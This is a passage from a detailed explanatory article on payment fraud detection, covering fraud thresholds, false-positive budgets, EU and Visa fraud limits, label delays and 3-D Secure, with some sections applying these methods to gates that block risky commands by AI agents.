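On a more recent product page, Visa says Advanced Authorization evaluates up to 400 attributes in less than a millisecond. The times in the table are hard to compare because they may cover different parts of the process. For example, Visa gives 20 milliseconds for producing the account-attack score, but says in a footnote to the same announcement that the system can evaluate up to 182 attributes and derive the score in one millisecond. Stripe's figure covers Radar's whole decision. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models* reports that a Mastercard purchase typically takes less than 300 milliseconds to get from the customer's tap or click through the network to the issuing bank, so scoring can use only part of that time.

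The scoring is fast because the company does most of the work before the purchase. It has already trained the model, built up the account's history and kept the counters current. It can also prepare an embedding for each merchant, a list of numbers that places similar merchants close together. During the purchase, it only has to fetch these records, update a few counts and run a calculation of limited size.

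*TransactionGPT* shows how large the difference can be. Training the best versions of each design for the main test took Visa's researchers 362 to 712 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). In a separate test of predicting the category of a customer's next merchant, one version with 56 million parameters took 0.27 milliseconds on a single processor. Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, took 84.9 milliseconds and was less accurate, even after the researchers fine-tuned it for the task.

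A gate for AI agents could save time in the same way if its operator prepared the right records in advance, such as a list of the storage volumes that hold production data.

### Models trained on transaction histories

Since 2025, payment companies have been building foundation models, which learn general patterns from large amounts of data and can then be used for many tasks. Many of these models learn by predicting a customer's next transaction, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word.

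*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on a sample of about six billion Visa transactions, made by 30 million cardholders over 26 months, grouped by card and ordered by time. For each transaction, the model predicts signals about the current one, such as whether it is abnormal, and the details of the next one. It uses at most 512 transactions per card, which caps the computation and covers more than two years for most cardholders.

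The model was 111% better at detecting abnormal behavior than the system then in use, by Visa's in-house measure. A version trained only to detect abnormal behavior was 96% better than that system, so learning to predict ordinary purchases seems to have helped. Yeh and colleagues tested the model on past data and were still working toward full production use.

The results in *TransactionGPT* suggest that features built by experts still matter a great deal. The researchers compared several models with a production system on another confidential Visa measure of anomaly detection:

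| Model | Change from the production system |
|---|---:|
| Purchase history, no expert-built features | −87% |
| One purchase with expert-built features | +8% |
| Purchase history with expert-built features | +7% |
| Improved design for combining the two | +19% |
| Improved design plus merchant-category information from a language model | +22% |

A model given only a single purchase and its features did about as well as one also given the purchase history. A likely explanation is that many of the features already summarize past activity, though Visa does not disclose what they are. The histories were also only eight transactions long. Adding the history helped only when the researchers found a better way to combine it with the features. Visa keeps the measure confidential, so readers cannot convert any of these percentages into a miss rate or a false-positive rate.

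In May 2025 Stripe announced a foundation model trained on tens of billions of transactions, and said it had raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and adapted to fraud detection, credit scoring and other tasks. In March 2026 Mastercard was training its own model on billions of transactions. According to Flinter, in early experiments it was better than current models at recognizing legitimate purchases like a wedding ring. Mastercard plans to combine the new model with its existing fraud models, which rely on features its data scientists have added, such as one that detects a sudden spike in spending.

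## Setting the threshold: the false-positive budget

A card issuer can't act on a fraud score until someone chooses a threshold. A low threshold catches more fraud but blocks more genuine purchases, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a purchase is fraudulent, *L* the loss that blocking it prevents if it is fraudulent, and *C* the cost of blocking it if it is genuine. Allowing the purchase has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which rearranges to

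*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is €100 and *C* is €5, the threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%. The issuer should therefore block a €100 purchase that is 95% likely to be genuine. Elkan derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and noted that refusing a large card purchase can be rational even when it is probably legitimate.

The formula changes slightly if every block costs money. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the bank has to investigate and contact the cardholder whether or not the purchase is fraudulent. The threshold is then *C*/*L*, or 5% in the example above. The two formulas differ more for small purchases. With *C* at €5, the threshold for a €5 purchase is 50% under Elkan's rule, but under *C*/*L* the purchase is never worth blocking.

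In Elkan's card example, the cost of a wrong refusal grows with the purchase. Approving a genuine purchase of *x* dollars earns the bank 2% of *x*, while refusing it costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses *x*, while refusing it is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. The cost of a wrong refusal, *C*, is therefore 20 + 0.02*x*, and the cost of a wrong approval, *L*, is 20 + *x*. The threshold is 15.5% for a $100 purchase and 3.8% for a $1,000 purchase, and it stays above about 2% however large the purchase.

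Both *C* and *L* are differences between blocking and allowing the same purchase. Elkan shows how easily people get this wrong, using a published credit dataset whose listed costs of granting and denying loans contradict each other because they are measured from different baselines.

Höppner and colleagues point out that the rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If a model ranks cases well but isn't calibrated, Elkan recommends trying different thresholds on real data and choosing the best one.

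### False blocks per fraud caught

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 purchases are fraudulent. A system catches 700 of them and blocks 0.2% of the 999,000 good purchases, or 1,998. It makes about 2.9 false blocks for each fraud it catches, and only 26% of its blocks are correct. With *b* as the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the ratio is

false blocks per fraud caught = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*rb*).

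If fraud fell by half and the system's own error rates stayed the same, the ratio would double to 5.7.

At €5 per false block and €100 per fraud, the false blocks cost €9,990 and the system prevents €70,000 of fraud. The system averages 2.9 false blocks per fraud caught, while the cost rule's threshold of 4.8% allows up to 20. That limit applies to the least suspicious purchases the system blocks, not to the average, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that the operator should block far more. Suppose a slightly lower threshold catches 50 more frauds and blocks 600 more good purchases. The extra false blocks cost €3,000 and the extra frauds caught save €5,000, so the operator gains €2,000. If lowering the threshold again catches another 50 frauds but blocks 1,500 more good purchases, the operator loses €2,500 on that step, even though the average is still only about 5 false blocks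 per fraud.

The ratio is still a practical budget. An operator can estimate it from past decisions without calibrated probabilities, and it shows how many customers the system bothers for each fraud it stops.

Staff time can set a tighter limit. If people spent five minutes on each of the 2,698 blocked purchases, they would need 225 hours. A team with 100 hours could check only 1,200, so the operator could send it the 1,200 purchases with the highest scores. The effective threshold then rises on busy days, when more risky purchases compete for the same hours. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* advises businesses comparing fraud systems to ask about both the false-positive rate at their target threshold and the work of running a manual review queue. (Review is also a third option besides approving and declining, with its own cost.)

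### How many good purchases systems decline

Stripe says Radar incorrectly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, Radar blocks roughly one legitimate payment for every fraud attempted. If it caught 70% of fraud, like the system in the invented example, it would make about 1.4 false blocks per fraud caught, half as many as that system.

False-positive figures for payment fraud are hard to check, because a blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback. The fraud-detection company Ravelin says there is no simple way to know the true false-positive rate. It recommends instead tracking the share of payments blocked, which measures the revenue at stake, and the chargeback rate, which measures the fraud that got through.

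The evidence on what a false decline costs is weaker still. Elkan's $20 and Höppner and colleagues' €10 are both illustrative figures. Researchers often count only the bank's own work. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes the cost of a false alarm as the administrative cost of handling it. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) made the same assumption when testing its method on 236,735 transactions from a large European card processor.

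A bank that counts only its own handling costs will decline too many good purchases, because it leaves out the lost sale and the customer who switches to another card. Höppner and colleagues note that a bank could add a cost for the friction a cardholder experiences. If a false decline costs €20 rather than €5, the threshold for declining a €100 purchase rises from 4.8% to 16.7%.

### Fraud limits in EU law

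Regulators and card networks set budgets too, but for the fraud that gets through. In the EU, most online payments require strong customer authentication, which means at least two kinds of proof from something the customer knows, has or is, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider skip this check for low-risk payments if its fraud rate is low enough. The ceilings are in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017):

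| Payment up to | Maximum fraud rate, online card payments | Maximum fraud rate, online credit transfers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

As under the cost rule, the tolerated risk falls as the amount rises. But each ceiling limits the fraud rate across all of the provider's online payments of that type, not the probability that a single payment is fraudulent. The provider must also compute a risk score for each payment and check for six warning signs, including unusual spending, malware and an abnormal location. If it finds any of them, it can't use the exemption.

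The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type over a rolling 90 days. It includes payments that passed strong authentication, and it counts fraud even if the provider later recovered the money. Suppose a bank handles €200 million of online card payments in 90 days, of which €100,000 is fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt low-risk payments of up to €250, but not €500.

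If fraud rises to €140,000, the rate reaches 0.07% and the bank must immediately tell its regulator how it plans to bring the rate down. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the bank loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250, but keeps it for smaller ones. It can use the exemption for those payments again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence. Auditors must check the model and the fraud rates every year, and an external auditor must do so in the first year and at least every three years after that.

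Several companies handle each payment, but according to the European Banking Authority (EBA), only the company that wants to use the exemption has to meet the ceiling. Poor fraud controls at a shop that uses another provider therefore do not disqualify a bank from the exemption.

These ceilings may change. The agreed text of a new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) contains no fraud-rate ceilings in its articles on authentication and monitoring. The EBA would instead draft the conditions for low-risk payments and the method for calculating fraud rates within a year of the law entering into force. The regulation would require the payer's provider to monitor every payment before executing it. A provider that failed to do so would be liable if the payer lost money.

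The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026, but Parliament still had to vote on the text before it could become law, as Berryman (2026) explained a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The rules would apply about 21 months after entering into force, according to IAPP's *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring*.

### Visa's limits for merchants

Visa applies its own limits to purchases made without the physical card, mostly online. A fact sheet from Visa (2025) defines a monthly ratio as the number of fraud reports plus disputes, divided by the number of settled transactions. A purchase that leads to both a fraud report and a dispute can count twice, although Visa excludes some cases that merchants resolve early.

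Visa classes a merchant as excessive if it has at least 1,500 reports and disputes in a month and their ratio to sales is at least 1.5%. The ratio limit was 2.2% in the EU, the United States, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region until April 1, 2026. A shop with 50,000 sales and 1,000 reports and disputes in a month has a ratio of 2%, but Visa doesn't class it as excessive because it has fewer than 1,500 cases. The ratio limits for acquirers are lower because each acquirer covers many merchants. Visa classes an acquirer as above standard at 0.5% and excessive at 0.7%.

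The payment processor Checkout.com explains the penalties in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. A merchant that breaches the limit more than once in 12 months pays $8 for each further dispute or fraud report. Since January 2026, an acquirer in the above-standard range has paid $4 for each.

Visa's limit is based on the number of fraud cases and the EU's on their value, so a €5,000 fraud counts the same as a €5 fraud under Visa's limit but a thousand times as much under the EU's. Neither limit penalizes false declines, so a shop could comply with Visa's by refusing every doubtful customer, and lost sales would be its only reason not to.

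### A million-dollar loss

Suppose a wrong deletion by an agent would cost $1,000,000 and blocking a harmless command costs $2 of an engineer's time. The operator should then block a command when its probability of being a wrong deletion exceeds 2/1,000,002, or about two in a million. At that threshold, the operator accepts 500,000 false blocks, costing $1 million in total, to prevent one such deletion.

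No classifier is known to be calibrated that finely. An operator would need to see about 1.5 million similar actions without a catastrophe just to be 95% confident that their probability of harm is below two in a million. By then the agent's developer may have replaced the model, and the new one may make different mistakes.

Probabilities from a test with a different base rate also need converting. Elkan proved that, when nothing else changes, this means multiplying the odds of harm by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. A 99% chance of harm in a test where half of the actions are harmful becomes about 9% if only one action in 1,000 is harmful in real use. The conversion assumes that harmful actions in real use look like those in the test, and it requires knowing the real base rate.

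When the potential loss is this large, the base rate alone can almost decide whether to block. If one action in a million would cause the loss, the average action has an expected loss of $1, and the gate should allow it unless evidence more than doubles the odds of harm. If the base rate is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $10, and the gate should block every action unless evidence makes harm at least five times less likely. Few operators could know the base rate of catastrophes to within a factor of ten.

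### When the loss has no limit

As *L* grows without limit, the cost rule's threshold approaches zero. The rule then seems to block almost everything, because hardly any action has exactly zero probability of harm. Elkan's card example avoids this because the benefit of a genuine purchase grows with its size. But the benefit of clearing out a scratch folder doesn't grow with the value of the database beside it.

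Part of the answer is that blocking an action rarely makes the task disappear. An engineer may do it by hand instead, and engineers delete the wrong databases too. Let *q* be the probability that the engineer causes the same harm, and suppose that every block costs *C*. Allowing the action then has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of *C* + *qL*. Blocking is better when

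(*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*.

When *L* is very large, the gate would block an action only if the agent is more likely than the engineer to cause the harm. A block doesn't prevent a loss that would have happened anyway, so the loss should be measured against what would happen if the engineer did the action instead.

If nobody needs to do the task, however, *q* is zero and the objection applies again. Often, skipping an unnecessary action that could ruin the company is the right choice. But the revised rule requires estimates of two tiny probabilities instead of one, so it is no easier to use. The objection is a good reason not to set a gate's threshold for catastrophic actions by the cost rule alone. Operators can instead fix the false-positive rate or limit the loss.

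### Fixing the false-positive rate

An operator can decide how many harmless actions to interrupt and then catch as many harmful ones as possible within that budget. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given false-positive rate, the best test blocks the actions with the highest likelihood ratios. The score therefore only has to rank actions in order of their likelihood ratios.

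Setting the threshold is also much easier, because the operator can score 100,000 ordinary actions without blocking any and find the score that only 100 of them exceed. Using that score as the threshold gives a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. If the company's agents take 20,000 actions a day, the gate will interrupt about 20 harmless ones a day.

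The operator can then check whether the budget is reasonable without estimating the probability of harm for each action. Twenty interruptions a day at $2 each cost $14,600 a year, so the gate pays for itself if it prevents at least one million-dollar loss every 68 years. The operator must still estimate how often disasters would happen without the gate, but a rough estimate is enough.

Fixing the false-positive rate does not limit the miss rate, which varies between gates, so the operator has to measure it separately. A single budget also applies the same rate to trivial and dangerous actions. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 daily actions can delete production data. The operator could allow a false-positive rate of 5% for those and 0.05% for the rest. The gate could then block a dangerous command on much weaker evidence while still interrupting only about 20 harmless actions a day, half of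 them among the 200.

### Capping the loss

Limiting the possible loss makes the cost rule usable again. If blocking a harmless action costs $2, the thresholds are:

| Largest possible loss | Threshold | False blocks accepted per loss prevented |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 2% | 50 |
| $1,000 | 0.2% | 500 |
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 500,000 |

An operator can test whether a probability is below 2% with about 150 harmless actions instead of 1.5 million.

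Payment rules already use such caps. The EU regulation lets a provider skip strong authentication for a contactless payment of up to €50, whatever the provider's fraud rate, if earlier contactless payments since the last check total at most €150 or number at most five. For small online payments, the limits are €30 per payment and either €100 in total or five payments in a row. The new EU rules would also require providers to offer customers spending limits, according to the law firm William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed*.

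For an agent, the operator has to reduce how much an action can affect if it goes wrong. Tokens with narrower permissions and delayed deletions both do this, and either could have protected PocketOS. The agent could also work on a copy of the database.

An operator would need to cap an agent's total losses as well as its loss per action. An agent that can lose at most $1,000 per action can still lose $1 million in 1,000 actions, which a script can carry out in seconds. The EU similarly limits the running total of payments as well as each single payment.

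## How payment systems learn whether a block was right

A bank usually learns of a missed fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, which may take weeks, but it may never learn that a block was wrong, because a blocked purchase leaves no charge to dispute. Payment companies need both kinds of information to measure a model's errors and train the next one, so some deliberately let a few suspicious payments through.

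### Labels that arrive late

Fraud models learn from past payments labeled as fraudulent or genuine, and many of these labels come from chargebacks. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud system, Manapat says a cardholder may take from a week to two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge. In the talk's example, a model trained at the end of December therefore uses no payments from after October, because many frauds from the last 60 days would still look like genuine purchases. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that the wait is limited because card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks.

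Investigators supply a small number of labels much sooner. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which investigators call cardholders about the most suspicious payments and label them as genuine or fraudulent. The system counts any other payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set time, such as a month. Frauds that the cardholder never notices therefore enter the training data as genuine payments.

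The researchers tested how best to combine the two kinds of label on more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. These are the results for the larger of their two datasets, covering 2014 and 2015:

| Labels used for training | Checked cards that were fraudulent | AUC |
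|---|---:|---:|
| Investigators' and delayed labels, in separate models whose outputs are averaged | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 0.87 |
| All labels from the past week, as if they arrived at once | 30% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and delayed labels, mixed in one model | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 25% | 0.94 |

Investigators' labels were the most useful for choosing the next 100 cards to investigate, because they came from similarly suspicious cases. But a model trained only on those labels had the lowest AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment. Training one model on all the labels wasted the investigators' work, because the delayed labels vastly outnumbered theirs.

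### Changing fraud patterns

Late labels do more damage when fraud changes quickly. Stripe says the fraud it faces has shifted from mainly stolen cards to a mix that increasingly includes rapid card testing. To simulate a sudden change, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from two non-consecutive months. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for the model trained on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the combined model.

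Regular retraining on delayed labels may not help much. In another test, where labels arrived 15 days late, 23% of the cards flagged by a model with no retraining were fraudulent. Daily retraining raised this only to 24%, while the combined model reached 38%.

Before the labels arrive, an operator can detect a change only if the payments themselves also look different. If thieves start buying the same things as ordinary customers, the scores may stay the same while fraud rises. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old labels alone can't establish how risky today's approvals are. Everything the operator has observed is consistent with all of today's unlabeled payments being fraudulent, and also with none of them being fraudulent. The operator has to assume some limit on how fast the risk can change. If the risk rises by at most *d* a day, then

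current risk ≤ average past risk + *d* × average age of the labels.

For example, if past risk was at most 0.3%, the labels are 60 days old on average, and *d* is 0.002 percentage points, current risk is at most 0.42%. The bound fails if fraud changes faster than the operator assumed.

### Why blocked purchases have no label

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied only payments that the bank had already authorized. If a system blocks a payment, the company never receives a label for it. This is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) illustrates the problem with a lender testing an AI system on old loan applications. The lender can check whether applicants the system would reject repaid their loans if a loan officer accepted them, but it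 has no repayment records for applicants the officer rejected and the system would accept.

A payment company can similarly use old data to test a stricter threshold but not a more lenient one. In an invented example from Manapat, a system processes a million payments and blocks the 100,000 with scores above 50. Of the 900,000 it allows, 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. If the company doesn't know how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent, its precision could be anything from 0% to 100%, and its recall anything from 0% to 91%.

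The gap also makes the next model worse. If the current model blocks every fraud of a certain kind, the new training data contain no examples of it, and a model trained on them may not learn to catch it. Manapat describes a company that repeats the same training procedure a year later and gets a much worse model. The main cause is that the first model has removed much of the fraud from the data, though fraudsters may also have adapted.

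### Releasing a random sample

The remedy is to let a random share of would-be-blocked payments through and wait for their outcomes. In Manapat's example, the company releases 5% of the 100,000 payments. Each released payment stands for 20, so the company multiplies the counts by 20:

| Payments | Fraudulent, observed | Genuine, observed | Weight | Fraudulent, estimated | Genuine, estimated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
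| Score below 50 | 10,000 | 890,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
| Score above 50, released | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

The threshold's precision is therefore about 80%, and its recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The company can now also estimate the false-positive rate at 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%. The company uses the same weights to train the next model, so that the payments it released also stand in for those it blocked.

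Releasing the same share of payments at every score is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and the company learns little by allowing it. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Each payment that goes through is weighted by 1/*π*, where *π* is the probability that it would. A fraud has a probability *π* of being counted 1/*π* times, so on average it counts once and the estimated total is correct.

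The same data can test thresholds that the company has never used. An example from the talk uses four payments with known outcomes. A genuine payment with a score of 10 and a fraudulent one with a score of 45 went through normally, so each has a weight of 1. A fraudulent payment with a score of 65 had a 20% chance of release, so its weight is 5. A genuine payment with a score between 50 and 62 has a weight of 4.

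| Block scores above | Weight blocked | Fraudulent weight blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 62 would let the genuine payment through without missing any more fraud. Four payments are far too few to justify that change, but with millions, a company can compare many models and thresholds this way.

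Large weights make the estimates unstable. A fraud with release probability *π* adds (1 − *π*)/*π* to the variance of the estimated total, which is 19 if *π* is 5% but 9,999 if *π* is one in 10,000. If 10,000 frauds each have a one-in-10,000 chance of release, the standard error is about 10,000, as large as the true total. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever a single payment with a very large weight entered or left the period.

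Releases also have to be independent of each other. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat suggests releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

### Does the weighting work?

The payment company Adyen tested the same weighting for another purpose, choosing adjustments to payment requests that make issuers more likely to approve them. Its system already made some of these choices at random. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compared the weighted estimates with a year of live tests and found a correlation above 0.8 in every week. Most of the variance disappeared after about a million transactions. Estimates from a model that predicted the outcomes directly correlated negatively with the live results.

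Weighting can fail if the company doesn't choose the labeled cases at random. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues weighted the investigators' labels, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell from 32% to 26%. Investigators had checked the riskiest payments, so the weighting gave the most likely frauds the least influence. At Stripe, the riskiest payments have the smallest chance of release, so they get the largest weights. Stripe also sets the release probabilities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them.

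Some companies may prefer to estimate the fraud rate among blocked payments without letting any through. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) tests ways to do this, including matching blocked payments with similar ones that were not blocked. The estimates were useful on a public dataset of 284,807 card payments. But each simulated blocking policy used only four features, and a real system that blocks nearly all payments of a certain kind leaves few similar ones to compare.

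Lenders have the same difficulty with rejected applicants. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found that inferring whether rejected applicants would have repaid improved credit models only modestly. Correcting for sampling bias when evaluating a model was more promising, and raised profit by about 8% when they used it to choose acceptance rates. The German lender Kreditech obtained real outcomes by granting 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it had accepted normally.

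### What the experiment costs

A payment company can set a budget for these losses. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows itself to lose $10,000 a month to fraud it deliberately lets through. If the average fraud costs $100, the budget covers 100 fraudulent payments. If 80% of blocked payments are fraudulent, the company can then release about 125 of the 100,000 it blocked.

Even with this small sample, the company could estimate precision with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 73% to 87%. The range for recall would be narrower, about 88% to 90%, because the company already knows how many frauds it allowed. Releasing 5% of blocked payments would give more exact figures but cost $400,000.

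The experiment is affordable because each loss is small, the company can stop at any time, and contracts already settle who pays for fraud.

A company can also have people check a random sample, which takes staff time rather than causing fraud losses. Deng simulated such audits on three financial datasets. In the blockchain transaction dataset, the system could decide 81.3% of cases automatically, but people still had to review 43.1% of all cases because many automatic decisions needed auditing. With too few audits, the evidence needed for automation took longer to accumulate.

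### When one release could be ruinous

For an agent that can delete a production database, the harm from a release experiment could far outweigh what the operator learns from it. If a gate blocks 20 commands a day, releasing 5% of them means running about one a day. If one blocked command in 1,000 would destroy the database, the operator has about a 31% chance of losing it within a year. Most of the other releases would only confirm that a harmless command was harmless.

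If the operator excluded from the experiment every command that can reach production data, those commands would have a release probability of zero and their weight, 1/*π*, would be undefined. The experiment then couldn't measure the gate's errors on the commands that matter most. A tiny release probability would hardly help, because the estimate would depend on one or two cases with very large weights.

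The operator can get labels more safely by running a blocked command on a copy of the database to see what it deletes, or by having an engineer judge the command, much as fraud investigators judge suspicious payments. A copy works only if it resembles the real system closely enough, and it can't show how an outsider would react to a message.

### The rule of three

The operator does observe what happens after the gate allows an action, but catastrophes may be so rare that none has happened yet. That doesn't make the risk zero. If each action independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability of none in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, that value is approximately

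*p* = 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without seeing a serious complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

If a company's agents take 20,000 actions a day, 30 days without a catastrophe give an upper bound of five catastrophes per million actions. At that rate, the agents would cause an average of three catastrophes in the next 30 days. In general, a period without a catastrophe can't rule out an average of up to three in another period of the same length.

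The rule also applies to the gate's miss rate. A gate that blocks all 50 catastrophic commands in a test could still miss about 6% of such commands. To show that its miss rate is below 0.1%, the gate would have to block 3,000 of them without a miss.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it is a poor best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. For example, an operator who multiplies the highest plausible rate of catastrophic commands by the highest plausible miss rate will probably overstate the danger.

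The rule can also be too optimistic. It assumes the trials are independent, but 10,000 deletions by one script in one folder are closer to a single trial. It also assumes the risk stays the same. If the developer replaces the agent's model, the operator has to start counting again or, as in Deng's method, assume a limit on how much the risk has changed.

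## Step-up checks: the choice between approving and declining

The suspicious version of Paul's €400 camera purchase had a 21% chance of being fraud, so his bank might ask for a one-time code before deciding whether to approve it. This is a step-up check, which a company requires only in doubtful cases.

Banks can use several kinds of step-up check. In a challenge, the bank asks the customer for proof of identity. This takes seconds and mainly stops thieves who have the card details but not the owner's phone. In a review, an analyst looks at the evidence and may call the customer, which can uncover more kinds of fraud but takes staff time. A timed hold delays the payment for hours or days while the bank makes enquiries or the customer reconsiders. Banks can also combine these checks, for example by holding a transfer until an analyst has reached the customer.

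### How 3-D Secure works

The usual way to challenge an online card customer is EMV 3-D Secure, a protocol from EMVCo, a standards body that the major card networks own. Before requesting authorization, the merchant sends the issuer a separate authentication request through the network. If Paul pays in a browser, the request must include his IP address and technical details about the browser, according to *3D Secure 2.0 data elements*, a guide for developers. If he pays in an app, the app's software gathers information about his phone and encrypts it, as EMVCo's *EMV 3-D Secure—SDK Specification* describes. The network decrypts it and passes it to the issuer's access control server, which decides whether to challenge him.

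If the risk looks low, the server authenticates Paul without asking him for anything. ACI Worldwide's *How to maximize frictionless rate for 3D Secure* calls this the frictionless flow. Otherwise the server issues a challenge, such as a code sent to his phone or a request to approve the purchase in his bank's app. If he passes, the merchant attaches proof of this to an ordinary authorization request, which the issuer can still decline.

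The path also affects who pays if the purchase turns out to be fraudulent:

| Path | What the customer does | Who normally bears a fraud loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frictionless authentication by the issuer | Nothing | Issuer |
| Successful challenge | Enters a code or approves in an app | Issuer |
| Exemption claimed by the merchant's side | Nothing | Acquirer or merchant |
| Data sent for information only | Nothing | Acquirer or merchant |

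IXOPAY's *Brand Specific Guidelines* lists the acquirer as liable for Mastercard's information-only requests. Broadcom's *Arcot EMV 3DS Recommendations 2H2023* (2023) explains that the issuer may not challenge the customer on these requests and, in exchange, the merchant stays liable for fraud. A merchant that wants to spare its customers a challenge therefore has to rely on its own fraud controls.

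### How many customers pass, and how much fraud remains

Figures on challenges come mainly from companies that sell fraud controls. In February 2026, Broadcom's Arcot service approved 58.5% of requests without a challenge and challenged 39.1% (Cooke, *Arcot 2026 Payments Report*, 2026). About 79.5% of the challenges succeeded, so out of 1,000 purchases, 391 were challenged and about 80 of those challenges failed. Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026* (2026) gives similar worldwide figures for January to July 2025, with 58% of authentications completed without a challenge and 76% of challenges successful.

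Neither success rate separates thieves from honest customers who mistyped a code or gave up. But even if one in 20 of Arcot's challenged purchases had been fraudulent, and all of those had failed, about three-quarters of the failures would still have been genuine purchases. Some of these customers probably tried again or paid another way, so a failed challenge isn't always a lost sale. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the UK's payments regulator, gives a more direct estimate of lost payments. One firm reported that the share of customers completing a bank payment fell by about 10 percentage points after a provider began requiring a card reader for first payments to a merchant.

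Official statistics cover the fraud that remains. These are the 2025 rates for domestic online card payments in France, from the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026):

| Type of payment | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---:|
| 3-D Secure with strong authentication | 0.06% |
| Strong authentication without 3-D Secure | 0.05% |
| 3-D Secure without strong authentication | 0.03% |
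| Neither | 0.13% |

Payments that went through 3-D Secure without strong authentication had half as much fraud as those with it, probably because banks exempt the payments they consider safest and choose them well. The 0.13% is a poor measure of what authentication prevents, because most of the money in that row comes from payments that merchants initiate, such as subscriptions.

In the European Economic Area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Bank transfers without strong authentication had a lower fraud rate than those with it. Many transfers exempt from strong authentication go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, where fraudsters have less to attack.

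### Approval for one exact payment

A one-time code would give little protection if a thief could get Paul to approve one payment and then use the code for another. To prevent this, Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation on strong authentication requires dynamic linking. The bank must show Paul the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. After Paul approves €400 to the electronics shop, nobody can use his code to take €4,000 or to send the €400 elsewhere.

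A bank can do this by computing the code from the amount, the payee, a secret key and a number it never reuses. When the payment arrives, the bank repeats the calculation and refuses the payment if the codes differ. It must also protect what Paul sees on the screen, because malware could otherwise display €400 while requesting a code for €4,000.

For a batch of transfers, the code has to match the total amount and the list of payees. It doesn't have to match the amount each payee receives, so the rule alone doesn't stop someone from shifting money between payees on the list.

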